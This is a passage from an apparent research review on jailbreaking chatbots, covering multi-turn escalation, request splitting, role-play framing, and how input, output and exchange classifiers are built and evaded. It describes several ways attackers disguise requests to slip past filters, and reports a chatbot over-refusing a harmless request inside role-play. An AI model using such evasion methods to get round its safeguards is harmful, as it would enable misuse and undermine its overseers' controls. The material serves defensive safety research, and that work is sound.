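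Several cooperative replies on a subject also make a harmful answer more likely, because another cooperative reply is a natural continuation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), which introduced Crescendo, compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one.

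One experiment measured the effect of gradual escalation on the largest Llama 2 model, using a mild example. Three successive prompts requested a short history of swearing in English, a short history of one swear word, and a paragraph "using it". At each step, the experiment compared the probability of a reply opening with "Sure" (compliance) with that of one opening with "I" (refusal).

| Steps in the conversation | Probability of compliance at the last step |
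|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of swearing, then history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, then the paragraph | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the last one names the word instead of saying "it" | Under 1% |

The prompts in the last two rows request the same paragraph. The model almost certainly complies when its own earlier reply supplies the word, and almost certainly refuses when the user does. Russinovich and colleagues then added the model's earlier reply one sentence at a time and found that the probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence, though one noting that the word was controversial interrupted the rise. The probability still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence, so the reply as a whole was responsible. These results come from one model and one harmless subject, but they show in detail how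 earlier answers can make the next one easier to obtain.

To test Crescendo on more serious requests, the researchers automated it with GPT-4. The program asks a question, reads the reply and writes the next question, for up to ten rounds. If the chatbot refuses, the program deletes that question from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times. This keeps refusals out of the history, where they would probably make further refusals more likely.

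The program made ten independent attempts at each of 50 harmful tasks. Overall, 56.2% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one attempt succeeded on 98% of the tasks with GPT-4 and on all of them with Gemini Pro. PAIR, which revises a single prompt, had average success rates of 40.0% against GPT-4 and 33.0% against Gemini Pro. GPT-4 also judged the results, with a second round of judging to correct its mistakes, so the exact figures are less certain than the ranking.

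Defences that work against single prompts may not work against attacks spread over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested an automated Crescendo attack on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that had held a range of single-prompt attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. Crescendo succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, according to the automatic scorer. The scorer's results did not always match the researchers' own definition of success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand and confirmed that the model could fail.

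A first harmful answer can also lead to others. In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used four existing attacks, including GCG and PAIR, to try to get 14 open models and Claude 3 Sonnet to answer 320 harmful requests. When an attack succeeded, they asked up to 11 ordinary follow-up questions about the answer, such as how one step affected the next, without any further jailbreak. On average, 53% to 65% of these questions received harmful answers, depending on the original attack. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure was 10% to 18%.

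Yang and colleagues also followed the first request with unrelated harmful questions, whether or not the attack had worked. Between 20% and 29% of these received harmful answers. They included questions that the original attack had failed to get answered, about 9% to 12% of the full set. Part of this gain may come from repetition, because each question appeared in about ten different conversations on average. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is better evidence of how a conversation affects a model than of current failure rates.

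More recent work confirms that multi-turn attacks remain a problem but makes the older success rates harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful tasks, giving every attack the same limits on turns, retries and strategies. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially with these limits and with the choice of judge. A high success rate therefore partly reflects how long an attacker kept trying. A combination of the best parts of Crescendo and another method, X-Teaming, outperformed both on 19 of 21 models, so attackers have already improved on the 2024 technique. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their tasks, turn limits, models, judges and stopping rules.

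### Is the gradual approach really the cause?

Studies disagree about what the extra messages contribute. *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that safety scores stayed stable for three or four turns and then fell sharply. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that success rises with the number of turns, and that prompts that look harmless alone become effective in a conversation. These results suggest that accumulated context eventually causes safeguards to fail.

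*M2S* (2025) condensed successful multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that these often worked as well as the original conversations or better. This result fits poorly with the idea that such jailbreaks depend on a slow build-up, as does *PsychJail*'s finding about the opening message.

One way to reconcile these findings is that a conversation helps an attacker find a jailbreak but isn't needed to use it. The chatbot's replies show the attacker which questions it will answer and what to try next. Once a route works, the attacker can put the same material in a single prompt. This may also explain why human attackers do so well. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a collection of 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people, and *AMT-X* reports that such attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had held automated single-prompt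 attacks below 10%. The results of *M2S* mean only that a check on the whole conversation would have to recognise the same material when it arrives all at once, not that checking one message at a time is any safer.

Splitting a request differs from escalating it because the conversation never has to reach a harmful answer. The user collects several harmless-looking answers and combines them. In the burglary example, one answer might explain how a common lock works, another might compare tools and a third might describe how locksmiths train. A hobbyist could reasonably want any of these. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* argues that a detector must consider the conversation history, since no single prompt reveals an intention that the user has split across turns.

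Checking the conversation history works only if all the parts of a request are in the same conversation. A user can put each question in a new chat, use several accounts, or ask different chatbots. Monitoring all of an account's conversations would catch some of this, but no company can see what its users ask elsewhere. The problem also exists partly in principle, as researchers have shown with a theorem about harmful results that consist entirely of permitted parts.

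*PsychJail* warns that a defence which scores only the final answer will miss how the conversation produced it. This gap matters less for a filter than for training, because a filter can in principle recognise complete instructions without knowing what came before. It needs the earlier messages when the answer can't be understood without them, for instance when a chemical is called only "the second ingredient".

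### Honest users and usable content

Novelists, teachers and security researchers use role-play, hypotheticals and gradual escalation for legitimate reasons. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts about games, players and stories. People who want a chatbot to play a pirate or a detective describe a character and ask it to stay in role, much as people writing jailbreaks do.

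Blocking the framing itself can block harmless requests too. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. But it also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-play prompts, and the training didn't protect it against other kinds of attack.

Framing sometimes changes what a reader can do with the answer. The tasks for Crescendo included a story in which one man cuts another with a knife during a fight, and a profanity-filled rant about inflation. Both broke the rules that the researchers were testing, but the story doesn't teach readers anything new about how to hurt someone. Here the fictional setting makes the content fairly harmless, so a successful jailbreak is no great cause for concern.

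The same list of tasks included instructions for making an incendiary weapon, which remain just as usable if a character reads them aloud, a professor presents them as history or a poet puts them into verse. A simple test is to remove the frame and check whether a working method remains. The locksmith's scene is fiction if removing its characters and dialogue leaves only a sense of concentration and a satisfying click, but if a working method is left, the story only changed how it was presented.

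The test is harder to apply to text that does harm when someone publishes it. According to a 2026 article in The Indian Express, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial language model to create a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party by calling it a "simulation". The result included images, hashtags and posts for different platforms, all of which could be used for a real campaign without changes. A novelist's request for a demagogue's speech presents a similar problem, since anyone can copy the speech out of the novel. A short extract that other characters interrupt and challenge is less useful as propaganda than a complete speech, but it may also be less useful to the novelist.

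Success rates often don't reflect these distinctions. Wei and colleagues counted any relevant answer to a harmful request as a success without checking whether it was accurate. Bisconti and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it gave technical instructions or merely engaged willingly with the request, so some of their successful poems may have produced little that anyone could use. They argue that because their judging was conservative, their rates are more likely too low than too high, but they acknowledge that language models used as judges tend to label too many answers unsafe.

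The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has proposed a more detailed way to rate jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Kumari reports that the framework considers what restricted capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is for others to discover. A role-play that produces only a menacing tone would score low on the first criterion, even if it worked reliably.

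Judging the content still doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help with security research. Testers attack networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they need methods that work. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security company LayerX got Claude to attack a network simply by saying that they were running such a test. The loophole was still open weeks after they told Anthropic about it. Closing it might stop some criminals, but it could also prevent companies from testing their own defences.

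A novelist can often accept a scene that doesn't explain how to pick the lock, and a teacher can usually explain a danger without giving instructions for causing it. But a security tester may need exactly the same code as a criminal. The tester has permission from the network's owner, which a chatbot can't establish from the wording of the request or from its own answer. The developer would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof of the user's identity and of permission to test that network.

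## Do filters catch the answers that reframing produces?

An output filter can in principle check a response for a working method, regardless of the locksmith's story. If filters did this well, reframing would often fail, because the filter would block the answer even after the user had persuaded the chatbot to give it.

### Six filters against ten attacks

Xin and colleagues disguised their 417 harmful prompts with ten published attack methods and ran six filters on the inputs and outputs of seven chatbots. Four of the methods clearly reframe the request: DeepInception, which uses nested stories; PAIR; Crescendo; and ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task.

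The table shows the results for GPT-4o with three of the filters: OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 acting as a judge. "Missed" means the filter flagged neither the prompt nor the answer.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Succeeded without a filter | Moderation service flagged the prompt | Moderation service flagged the answer | Moderation service missed | Llama Guard missed | o3 missed |
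|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 5% | 73% | 5% | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 76% | 29% | 57% | 39% | 3% | 1% |
| PAIR | 54% | 48% | 12% | 50% | 48% | 4% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 76% | 10% | 23% | 4% | 1% |

Because o3 missed almost nothing, Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every technique, and that earlier studies probably overstated how well jailbreaks work in practice. The percentages cover all the harmful prompts, including those GPT-4o refused, so a missed exchange isn't always harmful. DeepInception, for example, got past the moderation service 26% of the time but rarely got a harmful answer from GPT-4o.

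Reframing affects some filters much more than others. When the harmful prompts were undisguised, the moderation service flagged 77% of them, Llama Guard 96% and o3 99%. After ReNeLLM had rewritten the prompts for GPT-4o, they flagged 29%, 90% and 97%. The detection rate of GradSafe, a filter that looks for a characteristic pattern in a model's gradients, fell from 97% to 3%.

Crescendo got harmful answers from GPT-4o 43% of the time, but the moderation service flagged only 10% of all the answers and Llama Guard 11%. Even if every flagged answer was harmful, these two filters each missed about three quarters of the harmful answers. Only o3, which flagged 39% of all the answers, could have caught most of the harmful ones. GPT-4 classified the answers as harmful or not, and it may have applied a stricter standard than the filters, which would explain part of the gap.

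Most of the detection therefore happened at the prompt. The filters flagged Crescendo's prompts about as often as the undisguised ones, which is odd because Crescendo starts with innocent questions. This may be because the text the filters read stated the goal openly. A filter that read Crescendo's messages one at a time as they arrived would have much less evidence of that goal.

The filters with the best detection rates also have serious drawbacks. Prompt Guard, a small Meta model, flagged every undisguised harmful prompt, but it also flagged every harmless one. o3 flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, Llama Guard 6% and the moderation service 5%. These prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones, and the false positives included requests for a poem about the Holocaust and a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed. o3 also took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per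 exchange, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

The study appeared in July 2026, but the chatbots in it are old. The newest is a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and the five open models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Newer guard models are better at recognising clearly harmful answers, and newer attacks are better at disguising them, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

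Nine of the ten attacks predate most of these filters or do not account for them, and an attacker who knows about a filter can design an attack to get past it. Xin and colleagues tried this with TAP, a relative of PAIR that explores several rewordings at once. The ordinary version stops when GPT-4 gives the answer the highest rating for harm. The modified version continues until the answer also passes OpenAI's moderation service. With the filter in place, the modification raised the success rate against Mistral from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% for TAP without any filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4.

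The filter stopped about 70% of the successful attacks when the attacker ignored it, but only about 10% when the attacker tried to evade it. Xin and colleagues call this test preliminary, and it used one of the weaker filters. An adaptive attack on a filter like o3 would be more informative.

### Training a filter on disguises

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a more ambitious attempt to build filters that withstand such attackers. The constitution lists harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues turn these lists into training data in four steps:

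1. A model without safety training writes requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Programs and language models translate and paraphrase these texts, put them into the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several such changes.
3. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new attacks, including some that run over several messages.
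4. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, which helps to keep false positives down.

The disguises matter most for reframing because they present the same harmful content as a plain request, a role-play and a translation, always with the same label. This should teach the classifier to ignore the setting. Detection generally improved as Sharma and colleagues added more kinds of disguise.

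One classifier reads the prompt. A separate streaming classifier reads the answer and estimates, after every token, whether the *complete* answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training minimises

loss = λ × L + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where L is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier from forgetting how language works, and λ sets how much that counts. The label y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake costs much more than a hesitant one. Because the sum runs over every token, the classifier has to start predicting before the harmful part appears.

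In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimate exceeds a threshold. It can't undo this if the estimate later falls, so the highest estimate so far determines whether the answer has been stopped. Suppose the locksmith scene is harmless and the classifier's estimates over four tokens are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Scored token by token, the cross-entropy adds up to about 1.9. If each estimate is replaced by the highest so far, giving 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the total rises to about 4.9. The higher total reflects the user's experience, because one false alarm cuts off the rest of the scene.

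Training on the highest estimate alone is unstable because only the token with that estimate affects the update. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with the token-by-token version and gradually shift to the highest estimate over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier can recognise a harmful answer and still stop it too late. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged answer at the point where the system would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the part the user would have seen was already harmful.

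### Red teaming and the public demonstration

Anthropic tested the prototype in a competition run through HackerOne, which organises rewards for finding security flaws. It offered up to $15,000 for a single strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of 405 people invited, 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The lower end of that range is the basis for the more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours". Participants tried role-play, gradual escalation, splitting, encodings and versions of "Do Anything Now".

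None of the reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unrestricted model. No successful report used a familiar universal jailbreak, which leaves the harmful goal in plain view and tries to make the model comply anyway. Participants did better by rewording questions until they sounded innocent. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in sufficient detail, but only four did so for the hardest, so a different set of questions could have noticeably changed the result.

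Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, objected to the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Whether a partial success matters depends on the harm, because someone who lacks a single piece of information needs only one answer. The published results include partial successes, so readers can apply a stricter standard than Anthropic did.

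Sharma and colleagues then built the more practical version, covering chemical weapons, and tested it automatically. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 14% of held-out jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. Those attempts included disguises absent from the classifiers' training data, so the classifiers weren't just recognising old ones. But a program had assembled the attempts in advance and, unlike a person, couldn't study a refusal and try something else.

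The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase that Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

Anthropic let the public try to break the system from 3 to 10 February 2025 and set eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on them in more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another participant's method borderline universal because he had to supply parts of the answer to the last question himself.

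Role-play, encodings, and replacing harmful words with innocent ones were among the most successful strategies. A reframed request can therefore get past a model's training and two purpose-built filters, although Anthropic does not say how much role-play contributed on its own.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and retrained the classifiers against the attacks that were working.

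### Answers that look harmless on their own

The streaming classifier in this system read the answer without the prompt. Suppose a user has a chatbot call a lock a jam jar and the pick a spoon. The answer then looks like advice on opening a jar, and only the prompt shows that it describes picking a lock.

Sharma and colleagues had expected this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up a code. But Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers could hide the request from the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through a longer, harmless-looking text. The chatbot put the pieces together and answered in disguised language, so neither classifier received any obviously harmful text.

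Such disguises make the chatbot less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, and it scored 74.2% without a disguise, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about 85%.

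This loss gives some protection, especially against people who can't tell which steps are wrong. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that causes even less loss. Neither attack used a code that only the prompt could explain, so the loss from the jam-jar kind of disguise is unknown. A plain story probably causes much less loss than either attack because it can state the technical content in normal language, which also gives a filter a better chance of recognising it.

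### Reading both sides of the conversation

The exchange classifier closes this gap. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together after each small batch of tokens the chatbot writes. Its input therefore includes the agreement about what the jar and spoon stand for, followed by the advice about jam. A scattered request is also easier to detect this way, because the chatbot often reassembles it in its answer.

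Checking whole exchanges required no new training method. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier also worked well on them. But it was larger than the model that had previously checked the answers, so the new system needed about 50% more computation than the old one.

They then cut the computation by a factor of 5.4 with a *cascade* and other improvements to the software and models. In the cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes roughly 10% to one about three times its size, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because a flag leads only to another check.

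A two-stage cascade saves money but does not add a layer of protection, because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red teaming.

In the final version, a probe replaces the small classifier. It reads activations from all of the chatbot's layers and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. When the score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of exchanges, the larger classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

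final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1 give 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. If the threshold is below 1.2, the probe's score can still get an exchange blocked when the classifier misses the disguised text. A low classifier score can also cancel a false alarm from the probe, which is useful because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

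Anthropic ran another red-teaming programme for each version. It counted an attack as a serious failure of the defence if the attacker got answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. The comparison begins with a rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| Version | Chatbot | Serious failures | Failures per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the programme | Share of users' queries refused | Computation compared with the 2025 design |
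|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours testing the last version. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, it refused one query in 2,000. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate should be lower. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed when it protects Claude Opus 4.

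There were too few serious failures to rank the versions with confidence. If the last version had been no better than the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 failures on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. (This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they aren't.) The evidence is stronger for the three newer versions together, which had eight failures in 993,000 attempts, or 0.0081 per thousand. Reading the prompt and answer together therefore probably helps, but the final version's apparent advantage over the cascade could be chance.

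Conditions also changed between programmes. The classifiers protected different chatbots, though Cunningham and colleagues believe this made little difference. The researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave later participants sample questions with grading criteria. The higher reward and the sample questions should have made the newer versions easier to break, so the improvement may be larger than measured.

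All of these rates come from Anthropic's own programme. The participants were outsiders, but Anthropic built the classifiers, chose the questions, set the rewards and graded the answers. The UK and US governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI also tested various versions, but Cunningham and colleagues give no separate figures for those tests.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert red teamers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a jailbreak is found therefore depends on who is looking and what tools they have. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but the same had been true of the cascade within the programme.

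### How much does another layer add?

Companies often defend imperfect filters by pointing out that an attack has to get past several safeguards at once. The combination protects less if the safeguards fail on the same attacks.

Suppose users send 1,000 disguised harmful requests. The chatbot's training stops 90% of them, so the chatbot answers 100. Tested separately on harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests, the filter also stops 90% and misses 100. If the two sets of failures are unrelated, the filter misses about 10 of the 100 answers that the chatbot actually gives, and 1% of the requests succeed. If the filter misses exactly the answers that the chatbot gives, all 100 get through, and the success rate is 10%, the same as without the filter.

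In general,

share that succeeds = m × f

where m is the share of requests that the chatbot answers and f is the share of *those* answers that the filter misses. A filter's average miss rate can be a poor guide to f. If it misses 10% of harmful answers overall but 30% of those that the chatbot is likely to give, 3% of requests succeed instead of 1%.

Reframing tends to make the chatbot and its filter fail on the same requests. Both may treat a convincing story as ordinary fiction, particularly if they were trained on similar text. Sharma and colleagues built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model the classifiers protected, so the classifiers may have shared some of its weaknesses. Training them separately on disguised requests should have removed at least some of these.

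Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of each layer on a sample of prompts from their red teaming:

| Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Safety training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six out of seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three out of four of those that remained. The filters therefore added a great deal of protection where the chatbot's training had mostly failed. However, these prompts were a random sample that included many unsuccessful early attempts, whereas a determined attacker would keep only the best.

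In the test with TAP, such selection raised f from about 29%, for an attacker who ignored the moderation service, to about 90%, for one who kept searching for answers that would pass it. The filter was the same both times, but the second attacker had looked for cases where the filter and the chatbot both failed.

Layered filters are more useful when they rely on different evidence. This is the main argument for combining a probe with a text classifier, since their mistakes overlap less than those of two text classifiers. Adding more filters of the same kind adds less protection and increases false positives. Two filters that each block 1% of harmless answers can together block up to 2%.

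Operators can also monitor accounts for failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker fails 99 times on average before the first success. A novelist whose scene is wrongly blocked might rephrase it once or twice, but dozens of refusals on the same subject give the operator a good reason to look at the account.

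## How is resistance tested, and how do current chatbots compare?

Most of the evidence about Anthropic's classifiers comes from Anthropic. A fair comparison of chatbots from different companies requires that they all be tested in the same way, and that readers know how hard the testers tried to break them.

### Fixed lists of jailbreaks

The cheapest test is to send every chatbot the same prompts and count the harmful answers. The *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, used 1,000 prompts written by people, some with fictional settings or appeals to authority. It ranked chatbots by their number of violations until the company retired it in January 2025.

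A developer can do well on such a list without making a chatbot much safer. Suppose a filter stores the 1,000 prompts and blocks only exact copies. The attack success rate on the list would be 0%, but a user who changed one word would get through. Patching well-known jailbreaks one by one has a similar effect. OpenAI's updates stopped most of the "Do Anything Now" prompts in 2023, but automatically paraphrasing the most effective one made it work much more often.

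Keeping some prompts secret helps to detect this. Scale AI has published 500 of the about 1,010 harmful prompts in *Fortress*. If a chatbot resists the published prompts much better than the secret ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the published ones. But even the secret prompts are fixed, whereas a real attacker would reword a request after the chatbot refused it.

An average over a list of prompts can also hide the most serious failures. A success rate of 1% might mean that every prompt works once in 100 tries, or that one prompt in 100 works every time. The second case is much worse, because an attacker can reuse the working prompt.

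Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for comparing chatbots under the same conditions. MLCommons (2026) plans to build its jailbreak benchmark from attacks written as computer code, so that others can rerun them, and to revise its categories as new strategies appear. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none was as safe under attack as its ordinary safety rating suggested. Failing such a test is good evidence of a weakness, but passing it reveals little about attacks that aren't on the list.

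### What an adaptive test requires

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes attacks that got past 12 published defences, including filters and trained constraints such as circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The study tested each defence alone, so it doesn't show how well a commercial system with several layers would have held up. Some of the defences were designed to stop *prompt injection* rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads.

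The results differ greatly from the original ones because the attackers used knowledge of how the defence works. Computer security testers normally assume that an attacker has this knowledge. The modified version of TAP, which kept searching until its answers passed the filter, showed how much it can matter for chatbots.

An attacker can know the design without having access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, those who can see its token probabilities and those who see only its text. Ordinary chatbot users are in the last group, so tests that give attackers full access are more relevant to open models.

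An adaptive test also needs a realistic amount of computation. GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. A defence may appear to resist it only because the researchers stopped the attack early. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

Human testers often find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, collected 537 human-written jailbreaks, which did much better than automated single-prompt attacks. However, the human testers could send several messages and the automated attacks only one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human skill. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

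OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of processor time (about 80 processors running for a year) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) adds that outside experts also tried creative techniques that automated systems might not anticipate.

Finally, someone has to check the successes that the judge reports. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, so it may find text that makes the judge score harmless answers as harmful, instead of text that gets harmful answers from the chatbot. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as harmful, 1,000 failed attempts will produce about 20 false successes. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand for this reason.

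### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of leading chatbots. Timm and colleagues combined their 67 building blocks, most of them public, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer built the other 500 from techniques that tend to work.

All the attacks were static. Some included a follow-up message, but it was the same whatever the chatbot had replied. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack after seeing the response, such as PAIR and the automated version of Crescendo, because static attacks take far fewer resources to run in large numbers.

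The attacks used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half stated a harmful aim. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, were technical requests that should be harmful whatever purpose the user states. "How to get a gun to shoot a crowd at a public event" does not meet this standard, because a user could leave out the shooting and ask an ordinary question about buying a gun.

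Running every attack with every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages, separately for each chatbot and domain:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the survivors on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak.

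| Chatbot | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Expert guidance made attacks much more successful against the two weaker chatbots. For Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either chatbot, so someone who did could probably find more universal jailbreaks. The random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, which suggests the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

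Newer versions weren't always more resistant. An earlier round of tests found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 with expert guidance. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, but it did as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest chatbots, also had no universal jailbreaks in any domain.

Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. FAR.AI's newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) supports this to some extent. It reports critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which FAR.AI then helped the developers address. But the leaderboard tests complete products from outside, so it can't show whether the filters, the training or some other layer stopped a given attack. It also doesn't measure how often the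 chatbots refuse harmless requests.

### How the judge affects the count

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each answer on how far it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attempt counted as a success only if its answer scored highly enough on all three. They compared these verdicts with human labels for 600 answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

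The human labels also contained errors. When reviewers re-examined the 84 disagreements without knowing either verdict, they sided with the automated judge in 18 cases. The published error rates account for these corrections.

The judge's missed successes matter more here than its false positives, because a few false positives can't turn an ineffective attack into one that succeeds on 75% of requests. If the judge misses 23.6% of successes, an attack that works every time has a measured success rate of 76.4%, and an attack must really succeed about 98% of the time to reach the 75% threshold. Many attacks that work on 80% or 90% of requests would therefore not count as universal, and the true numbers for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably higher than those in the table.

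In biology, the judge missed a third of the real successes. If these misses were spread evenly, even a perfect attack would have a measured success rate of only 67%, and no attack could count as universal. The misses can't be entirely even, because the same test found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. Still, the good results for biology may partly reflect the judge's mistakes.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less likely to be due to successful jailbreaks that the judge missed. People read 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after the corrections found no successful jailbreaks. The judge was therefore probably not missing many harmful answers, although a sample this small could easily miss a rare attack that works reliably.

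None of the three scores measures whether the instructions are correct. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, as Anthropic's tests with disguised answers showed. Timm and colleagues cite more recent research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so they don't consider the loss a dependable safeguard.

### What finding none means

The random attacks limit how common universal jailbreaks can be, but they can't rule them out. If a share *s* of all possible combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random draws would all fail is

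(1 − s)¹⁰⁰⁰

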